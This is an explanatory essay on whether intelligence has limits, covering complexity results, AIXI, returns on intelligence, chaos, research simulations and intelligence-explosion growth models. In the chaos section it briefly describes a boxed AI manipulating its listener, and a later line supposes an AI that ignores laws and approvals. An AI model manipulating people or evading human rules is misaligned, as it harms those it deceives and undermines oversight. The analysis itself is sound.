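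In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% in October 2026 and rose to 96% in November. The rise came after Anthropic and OpenAI released, on the same day, proofs of an algebraic version of the conjecture. This version concerns the permanent and the determinant, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. To calculate the permanent, mathematicians choose one number from each row and column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same except that half the products have a minus sign, which allows so much cancellation that it is easy to compute. The new proofs show that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the grid's size.

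The fall in October came after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, holds that in the worst case every method for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least *c*<sup>*n*</sup> steps, for some fixed *c* greater than 1. Many other results about hard problems assumed it. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day, with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. For example, a method that took 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would need 2<sup>100</sup> steps for 10,000 variables, instead of 2<sup>10,000</sup>. But 2<sup>√*n*</sup> still eventually far exceeds any fixed power of *n*, so the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP.

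OpenAI's refutation also makes no difference to real computers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A theorem about how solving time grows with the size of a problem can be correct and important without affecting any problem that fits in a computer.

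### Hard in the worst case

P versus NP is about worst cases, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often perform well with much less compute than the worst case requires. Exact solutions can also take much less. The 2016 computer proof about Pythagorean triples showed that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is colored red or blue, some triple must be all one color. There are 2<sup>7,825</sup> ways to color the numbers, but a program for satisfiability problems, the family that includes 3-SAT, completed the proof in about two days on 800 processor cores. The problem had a lot of structure, which allowed the program to rule out enormous numbers of colorings at once. In 2006 another team found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points, although the general problem of finding shortest tours is as hard as 3-SAT.

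Even approximate solutions can be hard to find in the worst case. In 3-SAT, choosing the values at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than that, even when some choice of values would meet every condition.

Some problems also seem to be hard in nearly every case. Modern encryption relies on them, because a code would be useless if only a few of its keys were hard to crack. But nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and Basu and Sabin note that AI could find shortcuts for them even if P and NP differ.

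So some version of drug design is NP-hard, but that doesn't show that a machine can't design drugs. The drugs people want may be among the easy cases, though we can't assume that they are.

### The limit on matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication, the main computation in a neural network, is a rare case where the exact limit is known. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the ordinary way takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications, so doubling *n* takes eight times as many. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on larger matrices if each is cut into four blocks, and it can be used again to multiply the blocks. Doubling *n* then takes only seven times as many multiplications, and since 7 is about 2<sup>2.81</sup>, the total grows like *n*<sup>2.81</sup>.

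The best possible exponent can't be below 2, because the answer contains *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, according to Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Decades of work brought the record down to about 2.371 by 2024. Mathematicians had also proved that broad versions of the leading technique couldn't get below about 2.308, according to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems. That limit applied to one type of algorithm and left open whether another type could do better.

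In early October 2026 OpenAI published a method of another type that lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs that it works. One group showed that this kind of argument couldn't get below 9/4, but that was again a limit on a single approach. Then on November 24 OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better. For large *n*, doubling *n* must make the job take about 4.76 times as long, compared with 5.17 times at the old record and 4 times if the experts had been right.

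The proof is by contradiction and concerns networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. An algorithm that beat 9/4 could compress such a network repeatedly, until the network fell below a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately.

By the theorem, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices exactly takes at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions for every *n* of 2 or more, even if additions are free. For two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method. A better exact method can therefore cut the number of multiplications by a factor of at most 2,000 at that size, and known methods may fall far short of this. An AI developer could still avoid the limit by accepting approximate answers, using matrices that are mostly zeros, or designing a network that needs fewer multiplications.

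On the same day, OpenAI found the minimum number of steps needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, which dates from the 1960s, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points. The minimum is about *n*√(log *n*), at least for circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. For a billion data points, log *n* is about 30 and its square root about 5.5, so even the best method would reduce the number of steps by a factor of only five or six, ignoring constants.

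Experts had misjudged these limits in both directions. Those who expected an exponent of 2 thought matrix multiplication was easier than it is, and those who believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis thought 3-SAT was harder than it is. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence in an exponent of 2, although there was no strong argument for it. He had also expected that proving any limit above 2 would be nearly as hard as proving that P and NP differ. An expert's belief that something can't be done is therefore weak evidence unless a proof supports it. But there is now a proof that no machine, however intelligent, will find a general method for matrix multiplication with an exponent of 2.2.

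### The most intelligent possible agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom also worked on the DeepMind report, have proposed a measure under which intelligence itself has a maximum. They score an agent by how well it does, on average, across every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment comes with rewards for the agent to collect. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

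Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

where μ stands for an environment, *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments count for more. One that needs a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

AIXI is the imaginary agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible world, and gives higher probabilities to those described by shorter programs. As it acts and observes, it discards the programs that made wrong predictions. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, including the value of what it might learn. Other agents may do better in some environments, such as one that penalizes exactly what AIXI does, but none has a higher average.

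Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to find out what every possible program predicts. Some of those programs never produce their next prediction, and Turing proved that no method can always identify them. Hutter devised a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps for each decision, so a million times more compute lets it consider programs only 20 bits longer. A more efficient approximation from 2011 learned to play a simplified version of Pac-Man.

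Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether intelligence is bounded and distinguishes intelligence from speed. Intelligence is bounded on the Legg-Hutter measure, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. Speed could keep increasing long after intelligence had leveled off, at least until it reached a physical limit. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario of Hutter's in which digital minds live in a virtual world that runs faster and faster. The minds might notice only that the physical world outside seemed to slow down.

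This ceiling is less informative than it sounds. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score or a person's, so nobody knows how far apart they are. Two agents with similar scores could also differ hugely in what they can do in one particular world.

A more basic objection, which Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, is that average performance across all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that is supposed to be useful in this one. One remedy is to count only tasks that people care about, but such a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The weights in the average also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists often treat as negligible, but even ten bits can change a weight a thousandfold. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a badly chosen language,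 AIXI would assign such a high probability to disaster after any departure from its routine that it would never explore.

AIXI also assumes unlimited computation. Real agents have limited time and energy to think before they must act, and the best way to think within those limits may be very different from AIXI's. The measure is good evidence that "unlimited intelligence" needn't mean anything, but a poor guide to how capable a real machine could become.

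### Do these limits separate machines from people?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people. For any consistent machine that proves theorems, Gödel's method produces a true statement that the machine can't prove, yet a human mathematician can apparently see that it is true. The usual reply is that the mathematician sees only that the statement is true *if* the machine's axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. People can't be certain that their own reasoning is consistent, and it often isn't. Penrose suspects that consciousness depends on physical processes no computer can simulate. If so, people would have an ability that digital machines lack, but there is little evidence for such processes.

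If people and machines face the same mathematical limits, those limits alone favor neither, but they do affect how much extra compute helps. With a million times as much compute as its rival, a machine can handle problems a million times larger if the work grows in proportion to their size, and a thousand times larger if it grows with the square of their size. If the work doubles with each added item, the machine can handle only about 20 more items than its rival. To do much better on such problems, it has to find structure in them that its rival has missed.

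Once a machine has found and published a better method, people can use it too. They can now use OpenAI's method for multiplying matrices, and no future machine will find one with a lower exponent. People have long known how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child.

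## How much more can a smarter mind achieve in the world?

Most of what people want, such as a cure for cancer, leaves much more room for improvement than tic-tac-toe. How much a smarter mind could help depends on what else the task needs. An air force with idle planes gains a lot from another pilot, while one with no spare planes gains very little. Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, uses this example to argue that people should ask about a task's returns on intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with the task and how soon.

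Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think they would transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust." He finds it equally implausible that they would add very little. His guess is that they would run short of other things:

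- *Speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and fears can hold back technology that works, as he thinks they have with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
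- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expects these shortages to matter most at first. Over time, intelligence can get around some of them, for example by replacing slow experiments on animals with faster ones on cells in a dish, or by building the accelerator that supplies the missing data. But he still expects factors other than intelligence to limit what even much smarter AI could add. Someone replying to *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong doubts this, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

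### Waiting for experiments

Waiting for an experiment limits how much faster a project can go, just as an hour of human checking does. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. Suppose a research team spends a tenth of a project waiting for experiments. If the team does everything else *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*)

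Thinking ten times faster makes the project 5.3 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster, so the first hundredfold increase in thinking speed gives nearly all the possible gain.

The limit is much lower where waiting takes up most of the time. Suppose a new treatment takes two years to find and ten years to test on patients. If AI found it ten times faster, patients would get it after 10.2 years instead of 12. Such delays are a problem for Amodei's boldest claim, which is about biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he expects most other advances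 in medicine to follow from them.

His evidence for the tenfold increase is suggestive. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which points to skill more than luck, although one success may also bring a scientist more money and better students for the next. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Hindsight makes such connections look easier than they were, but slow experiments can't easily explain a delay of 25 years.

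Amdahl's law limits how soon a particular treatment arrives, but not how many arrive each year. If labs found ten times as many promising treatments and hospitals could test them side by side, then after the first decade ten times as many would reach patients every year. Hospitals would need far more volunteers, staff and money for this, any of which could also run short.

Better thinking can also shorten the wait. If the team in the first example planned well enough to need only half as many experiments, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. The maximum therefore depends heavily on how much evidence a better reasoner would need.

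### "Thinkism" and the falling apple

Kevin Kelly doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything, and has also argued that greater intelligence would matter less than people think. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) coined the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. Kelly thinks "not much" would really happen the next day. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He expects AI to speed science up, perhaps a lot, but not to make discoveries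 instant.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, tells a story to show how much a better reasoner could learn from very little data. In a world where Einsteins are common, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about a month and a half, people have received some four million bits, which form a single picture from another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. By then people have guessed how many dimensions the other universe has, and after a few more pictures they know much of its physics. Eventually they outwit the aliens sending the pictures, who think far more slowly. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

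The theory behind the story is sound. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. A scientist who tests a thousand equally likely explanations one at a time needs about 500 tests on average, but ten would be enough if each test ruled out half of those remaining. People rarely get close to that, so Yudkowsky is right that a limit can exist and still be far above anything people have achieved. One step of the story also has a real counterpart. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a method that could recover the number and size of a message's dimensions from a bare string of bits.

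The falling apple is a much weaker example, because a video can contain many bits but few that bear on gravity. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the computational physicist titotal argues that a few frames would be enough to suggest that solid objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate downward. After that, each new frame mostly repeats the last.

Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but the force between two apples half a meter apart is only about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a billionth of a meter. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently through a slip in dividing by the apple's mass.) One pixel of a webcam picture a meter wide covers about 400,000 times that distance, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times the force. A viewer would see two apples falling side by side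 without moving closer together, which looks like evidence against Newton's law. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would explain the video just as well, without a giant unseen planet below the frame.

Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with very heavy lead balls, and shield it from drafts, to measure the gravitational attraction between two objects. titotal argues that no amount of intelligence can replace this kind of equipment. The pictures of an apple and some grass that illustrate the argument are computer graphics, made by software that contains no theory of gravity to discover.

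Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would be considering general relativity, perhaps not as its leading theory. A machine that could list every simple set of equations would include general relativity. But a theory is of little use without evidence that favors it over the others, and the apple doesn't provide that evidence.

Real AI systems start with far more data than three frames of video, so the practical question is how many discoveries can be made from data people already have. The protein-folding part of Kelly's scenario is a good test. AlphaFold can often predict the structure of a natural protein in minutes, where a laboratory might take months. It trained on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over half a century. Kelly was right that the data had to come from experiments, and Yudkowsky was right that a better method could learn far more from the data than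 people had, and could then replace many further experiments.

Particle physics fits Kelly's view better. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, mostly because they needed a bigger collider. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, adds the case of Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, centuries of planetary observations and the experiments on light that prompted Einstein's theory. This example supports Kelly only in part. An Archimedes who thought 10,000 times faster might have invented the algebra and calculus in a few weeks, but he could not have obtained the observations and experimental results just by thinking.

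*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. If a system did this using only what scientists knew shortly beforehand, it would show that the scientists already had enough evidence and were slow to see it.

### Chaos and prediction

Some data stop being useful for prediction after a while, however well a machine uses them, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Errors grow about a thousandfold in ten doublings (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024), so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days. Each further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days, and would probably take much more work than the last.

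*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an article for the research group AI Impacts, uses chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. It reports that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when the average weather for the time of year is a more accurate forecast. Better instruments and computers could extend this limit, but not indefinitely, because quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos eventually makes it large enough to see.

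Small errors can make prediction impossible very quickly. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, to the width of a bumper. No player can launch a ball with an error smaller than an atom's width, so no player can plan the thirteenth bounce.

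People may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a typical story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that no human could follow. If chaos in the brain makes some behavior unpredictable, no machine could plan such a chain. But ordinary manipulation doesn't need such precision. A swindler who emails a million people can expect some replies without knowing who will send them.

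Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact behavior isn't. For example, we can know how often it rains in Paris in May without being able to predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. A superintelligence might find patterns in these systems that people have missed, but it couldn't recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

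*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that if this argument showed that a machine couldn't outsmart humanity, it would also show that humans can't make plans that work, yet they do so in the same chaotic world. To show that a machine couldn't do much better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are, and scientists keep finding more. This seems right. Chaos limits how good certain predictions can be, but it doesn't limit planning to anywhere near the human level.

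### Controlling what nobody can predict

Planners can often avoid needing a prediction. A farmer who builds a greenhouse no longer needs to know the date of the last frost. The same reply to the chaos argument gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of another rod. It normally moves chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright, which makes its behavior easy to predict.

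Frequent correction also limits errors. If errors double every two days, an initial error grows about a thousandfold over 20 days without adjustment. Measuring the system every two days and correcting its course keeps the error from more than doubling between corrections. Aircraft fly through turbulence this way, without a forecast of every gust.

According to a LessWrong comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, control usually means avoiding situations that would require genius. According to another comment, on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. In pinball, that might mean keeping the ball away from the bumpers or tilting the table.

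Control requires power as well as intelligence. A farmer needs glass and money to build a greenhouse, and a pilot needs engines strong enough to correct the aircraft's course. No one can supply enough energy to push a hurricane back on course every two days, however well they understand it. So chaos makes a machine without resources much weaker than its intelligence would suggest, but it limits a machine less if that machine can rebuild its surroundings.

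### A simulation of smarter researchers

Luuk, of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tried to calculate how much intelligence speeds up discovery. The study simulates a researcher who tests hypotheses one at a time. At the start, the simulated researcher has already confirmed 10 or 70 of the 100 real hypotheses. The value of a hypothesis depends on which others the researcher has accepted, and some can't be tested until others have been confirmed. In most scenarios the list also contains 300 or 900 duds, which never lead anywhere.

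The model represents intelligence as a single number, the chance that the researcher picks the best hypothesis available instead of a random one. An ordinary researcher has a 10% chance and a superintelligence a 90% chance. Luuk also included a nearly random researcher with a chance of 0.09%, a thousandth of the superintelligence's. A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, whoever runs it. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses also need official approval, which makes their tests 5 or 20 times longer. Luuk ran each combination of scenario and intelligence level 100 times and recorded how long the researcher took to make every discovery it could reach.

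| Scenario | Ordinary researcher's time | Superintelligence's time | Speedup from a ninefold advantage | Speedup from a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Most facts known, 300 duds | 98 | 13 | 7.5 | 23 |
| Digital, few facts known | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 77 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 52 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Physical, few facts known | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 | 82 |
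| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 | 43 |

A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses on the list are productive, a researcher with intelligence β picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. When half the list is productive, the ordinary researcher succeeds 55% of the time and the superintelligence 95%, only 1.7 times as often. When one in a hundred is productive, they succeed 10.9% and 90.1% of the time, so the superintelligence succeeds 8.3 times as often. The nearly random researcher would then succeed 1.1% of the time, mostly by luck, and the superintelligence about 83 times as often.

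Luuk sees a dilemma for people who predict that a superintelligence would very quickly develop new technology. Intelligence speeds up research a lot only when most ideas are bad, but sorting good ideas from bad ones in the physical world requires slow tests. Even a perfect researcher, who never picks a bad hypothesis while a good one is available, needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario without approvals. Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, such as looking for flaws in software, where tests can be nearly instant.

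Luuk's simulation clearly shows that a large speedup doesn't guarantee a quick finish, since a machine could be 80 times faster than its rivals and still take years. But the ceiling on the speedup comes from the definition of intelligence, not from a discovery about minds. A researcher who already picks the best hypothesis 10% of the time can improve at most tenfold, because the maximum is 100%. The possible improvement therefore depends on how often human scientists pick the best hypothesis, and the simulation can't show whether that is 10% or 0.1% of the time.

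The simulated researcher's only skill is also choosing well from a list of hypotheses. It can't add to the list, settle a question by reasoning or run two tests at once. Most importantly, it can't invent a faster test. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption, and defends it by pointing out that scientists would have to check a new method with slow experiments too. But they would have to do that only once. Suppose a project needs ten tests of 100 units each, about as many as the superintelligence ran in the physical scenario. If the superintelligence first spent 100 units validating a method that made every later test ten times faster, it would finish in 200 units instead of 1,000. That would be about 44 times faster than the ordinary researcher, far above the supposed ceiling of nine.

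Luuk rightly presents the simulation as an illustration of an argument, not as a model of real AI. It shows what follows if intelligence mainly means choosing well among slow tests. That view of intelligence seems too narrow, because the discoveries in biology that Amodei lists are largely new tools and methods, such as better microscopes and cheaper genome sequencing.

The approvals, which stand for human constraints, reduced the ninefold researcher's advantage in the digital scenario from 8.6 to 2.8. A faster researcher spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission. This reduction depends on the researcher waiting. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect the law, but an AI that didn't would be slowed only by the rules that somebody could enforce.

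### Problems with no clear answer

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that many important problems are much less well defined than scientific hypotheses, which can at least be tested. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems. But most decisions concern people, markets or ecosystems, where information is incomplete and new things keep happening. He thinks extra reasoning brings diminishing returns there, because there is only so much reliable information to reason from. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no machine could predict which person will commit which crime at what moment.

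Heylighen also argues that there are too many possibilities to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world has no fixed list of moves. An AI that set out to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and concrete rot, and for how its plans would affect one another. He concludes that no amount of computing power could make such an AI nearly all-powerful.

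Chess is an odd example, because engines beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of those 10<sup>88</sup> games. They only need to choose better than their opponents. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by learning which next steps are relevant. His calculation rules out a machine that always finds the best possible plan, but a machine could be much better than people without doing that. People also build dams and win wars without a complete list of obstacles.

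His point about information is harder to answer. If the facts that would settle a question don't exist yet, or nobody has recorded them, a smarter analyst can only estimate the odds more accurately. Forecasting contests can measure the improvement. Even a small one can be worth a lot to someone who uses such estimates often. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets can expect to be 400 bets ahead after 10,000 of them. Luck typically shifts that total by only about 100, so a loss is very unlikely. Insurers and casinos make money this way without predicting any single fire or spin of the wheel.

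Better odds help much less with decisions that come up only once. Starting a war with a 52% chance of winning is nearly as risky as starting one with a 50% chance. A smarter planner might do more good by finding a third option that doesn't depend on winning a war. Heylighen's argument doesn't rule that out, because it concerns how well anyone can predict the results of a plan and doesn't address how many good plans people have overlooked.

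## Does each gain in machine intelligence get harder to make?

Each improvement in AI may take more research than the last. If so, progress could level off far below any physical or mathematical limit. I. J. Good expected instead that machines designing machines would make each improvement come sooner. The outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning how much AI improves for each increase in research effort.

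### Ideas get harder to find

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that a field's research productivity, the progress it makes per unit of research effort, typically falls as the field matures. Their best-known example is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014 chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research effort this took grew by about 7% a year, and by 2014 it was about 18 times what it had been in 1971.

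In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so handing the research to machines wouldn't remove it. Even a slow decline in research productivity adds up over many generations of AI. If each generation took 10% more research than the last, the fiftieth would take more than 100 times as much as the first.

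Thorstad also argues that computing power has grown much faster than machine intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. This argument is weaker, because whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, such as Elo ratings in chess. The rapid progress since 2022 doesn't refute the argument, since AI companies used exponentially growing amounts of compute and staff to achieve it.

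Defenders of the intelligence explosion need a reason to think that AI research will be different. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed to Alan Turing, who seemed only slightly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

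François Chollet raised a historical objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, because scientists build computers and instruments that help them do more science, yet it has used exponentially growing resources to make roughly steady progress. Yudkowsky replied that science has improved almost everything except the scientists' brains, the part that an intelligence explosion would improve. Evolution did improve brains, and getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

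Yudkowsky is right that the loop Chollet described leaves out the most important step. Yudkowsky's evolutionary example is good evidence that gains didn't become rapidly harder up to human intelligence, but it provides little evidence about gains above that level.

### When does progress speed up?

Economists have an equation for the race between growing research effort and harder ideas. Ord takes it from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones and applies it to AI:

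rate of progress = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

*A* is the level of the technology, here the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of each unit of compute. *L* is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.
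- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 1.41 unless labor increases.

Dividing the equation by *A* gives the growth rate, δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>, which is progress as a fraction of the present level. With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises. A company can keep it steady only by hiring more people.

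Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labor is then the compute available, *C*, multiplied by how much work each unit of compute does, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives

rate of progress = δ *C*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Better software now supplies more researchers on the same chips, but it also uses up the easier ideas. If λ is larger than β, the exponent on *A* is above 1 and growth accelerates, while a smaller λ means growth slows. Growth can accelerate even with *C* fixed, which matters because, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes, skeptics often doubt that anyone could build better chips fast enough.

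Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so the exponent is 1.3. When *A* doubles, the extra AI researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.74, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 1.41, which leaves it 1.23 times as high. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take less than ten months and the tenth eight weeks. All ten would take 4.7 years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. According to the equation, *A* would reach infinity after 5.3 years.

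With the two values swapped, the exponent is 0.7. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by only 1.41, and the harder ideas divide it by 1.74. The second doubling then takes almost 15 months, the tenth takes six and a half years, and all ten take about 30 years. AI does all the research in both examples, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion.

The equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in its quality. Ord points out that it could therefore understate the explosion, since AIs doing research could also work on becoming more intelligent. But unlimited AI labor might not help much with tasks whose results nobody can score reliably.

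The form of the equation is also an assumption. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggests that designing machines may be like chess, where more computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows barely faster than linearly. Ord warns that no finite stretch of data can show whether a process would eventually explode, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has reached.

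### How short can a generation get?

The infinity after 5.3 years depends on treating progress as continuous. But developers have to finish an improved system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

A process can reach infinity by a certain date only if it fits in infinitely many generations before then. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. But if every generation took at least a month, at most 48 would fit into those four years, and 48 finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

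Generation times also have to shrink fast enough. If the first generation took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time would grow without limit and the process would never reach infinity.

Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to bring generation times close to zero. A new technology for printing chips takes decades, and a better way to train a model from scratch takes months. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

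A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. If a system's score were squared every month, it would go from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million in three months without ever becoming infinite. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to normally follow this pattern, growing faster than exponentially but never infinitely fast. As AI takes over the research, progress would accelerate from a human pace to a machine pace, continue at that pace for a while, and then flatten out at some ceiling. Ruling out infinite growth is therefore not very reassuring, because AI could pass human ability long before growth flattened out.

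### The jobs that only people can do

The derivation assumed that AI could do all the research. If people still have to do part of it, that part can hold back the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual models assume that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. These models imply, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

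In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed

*L*(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

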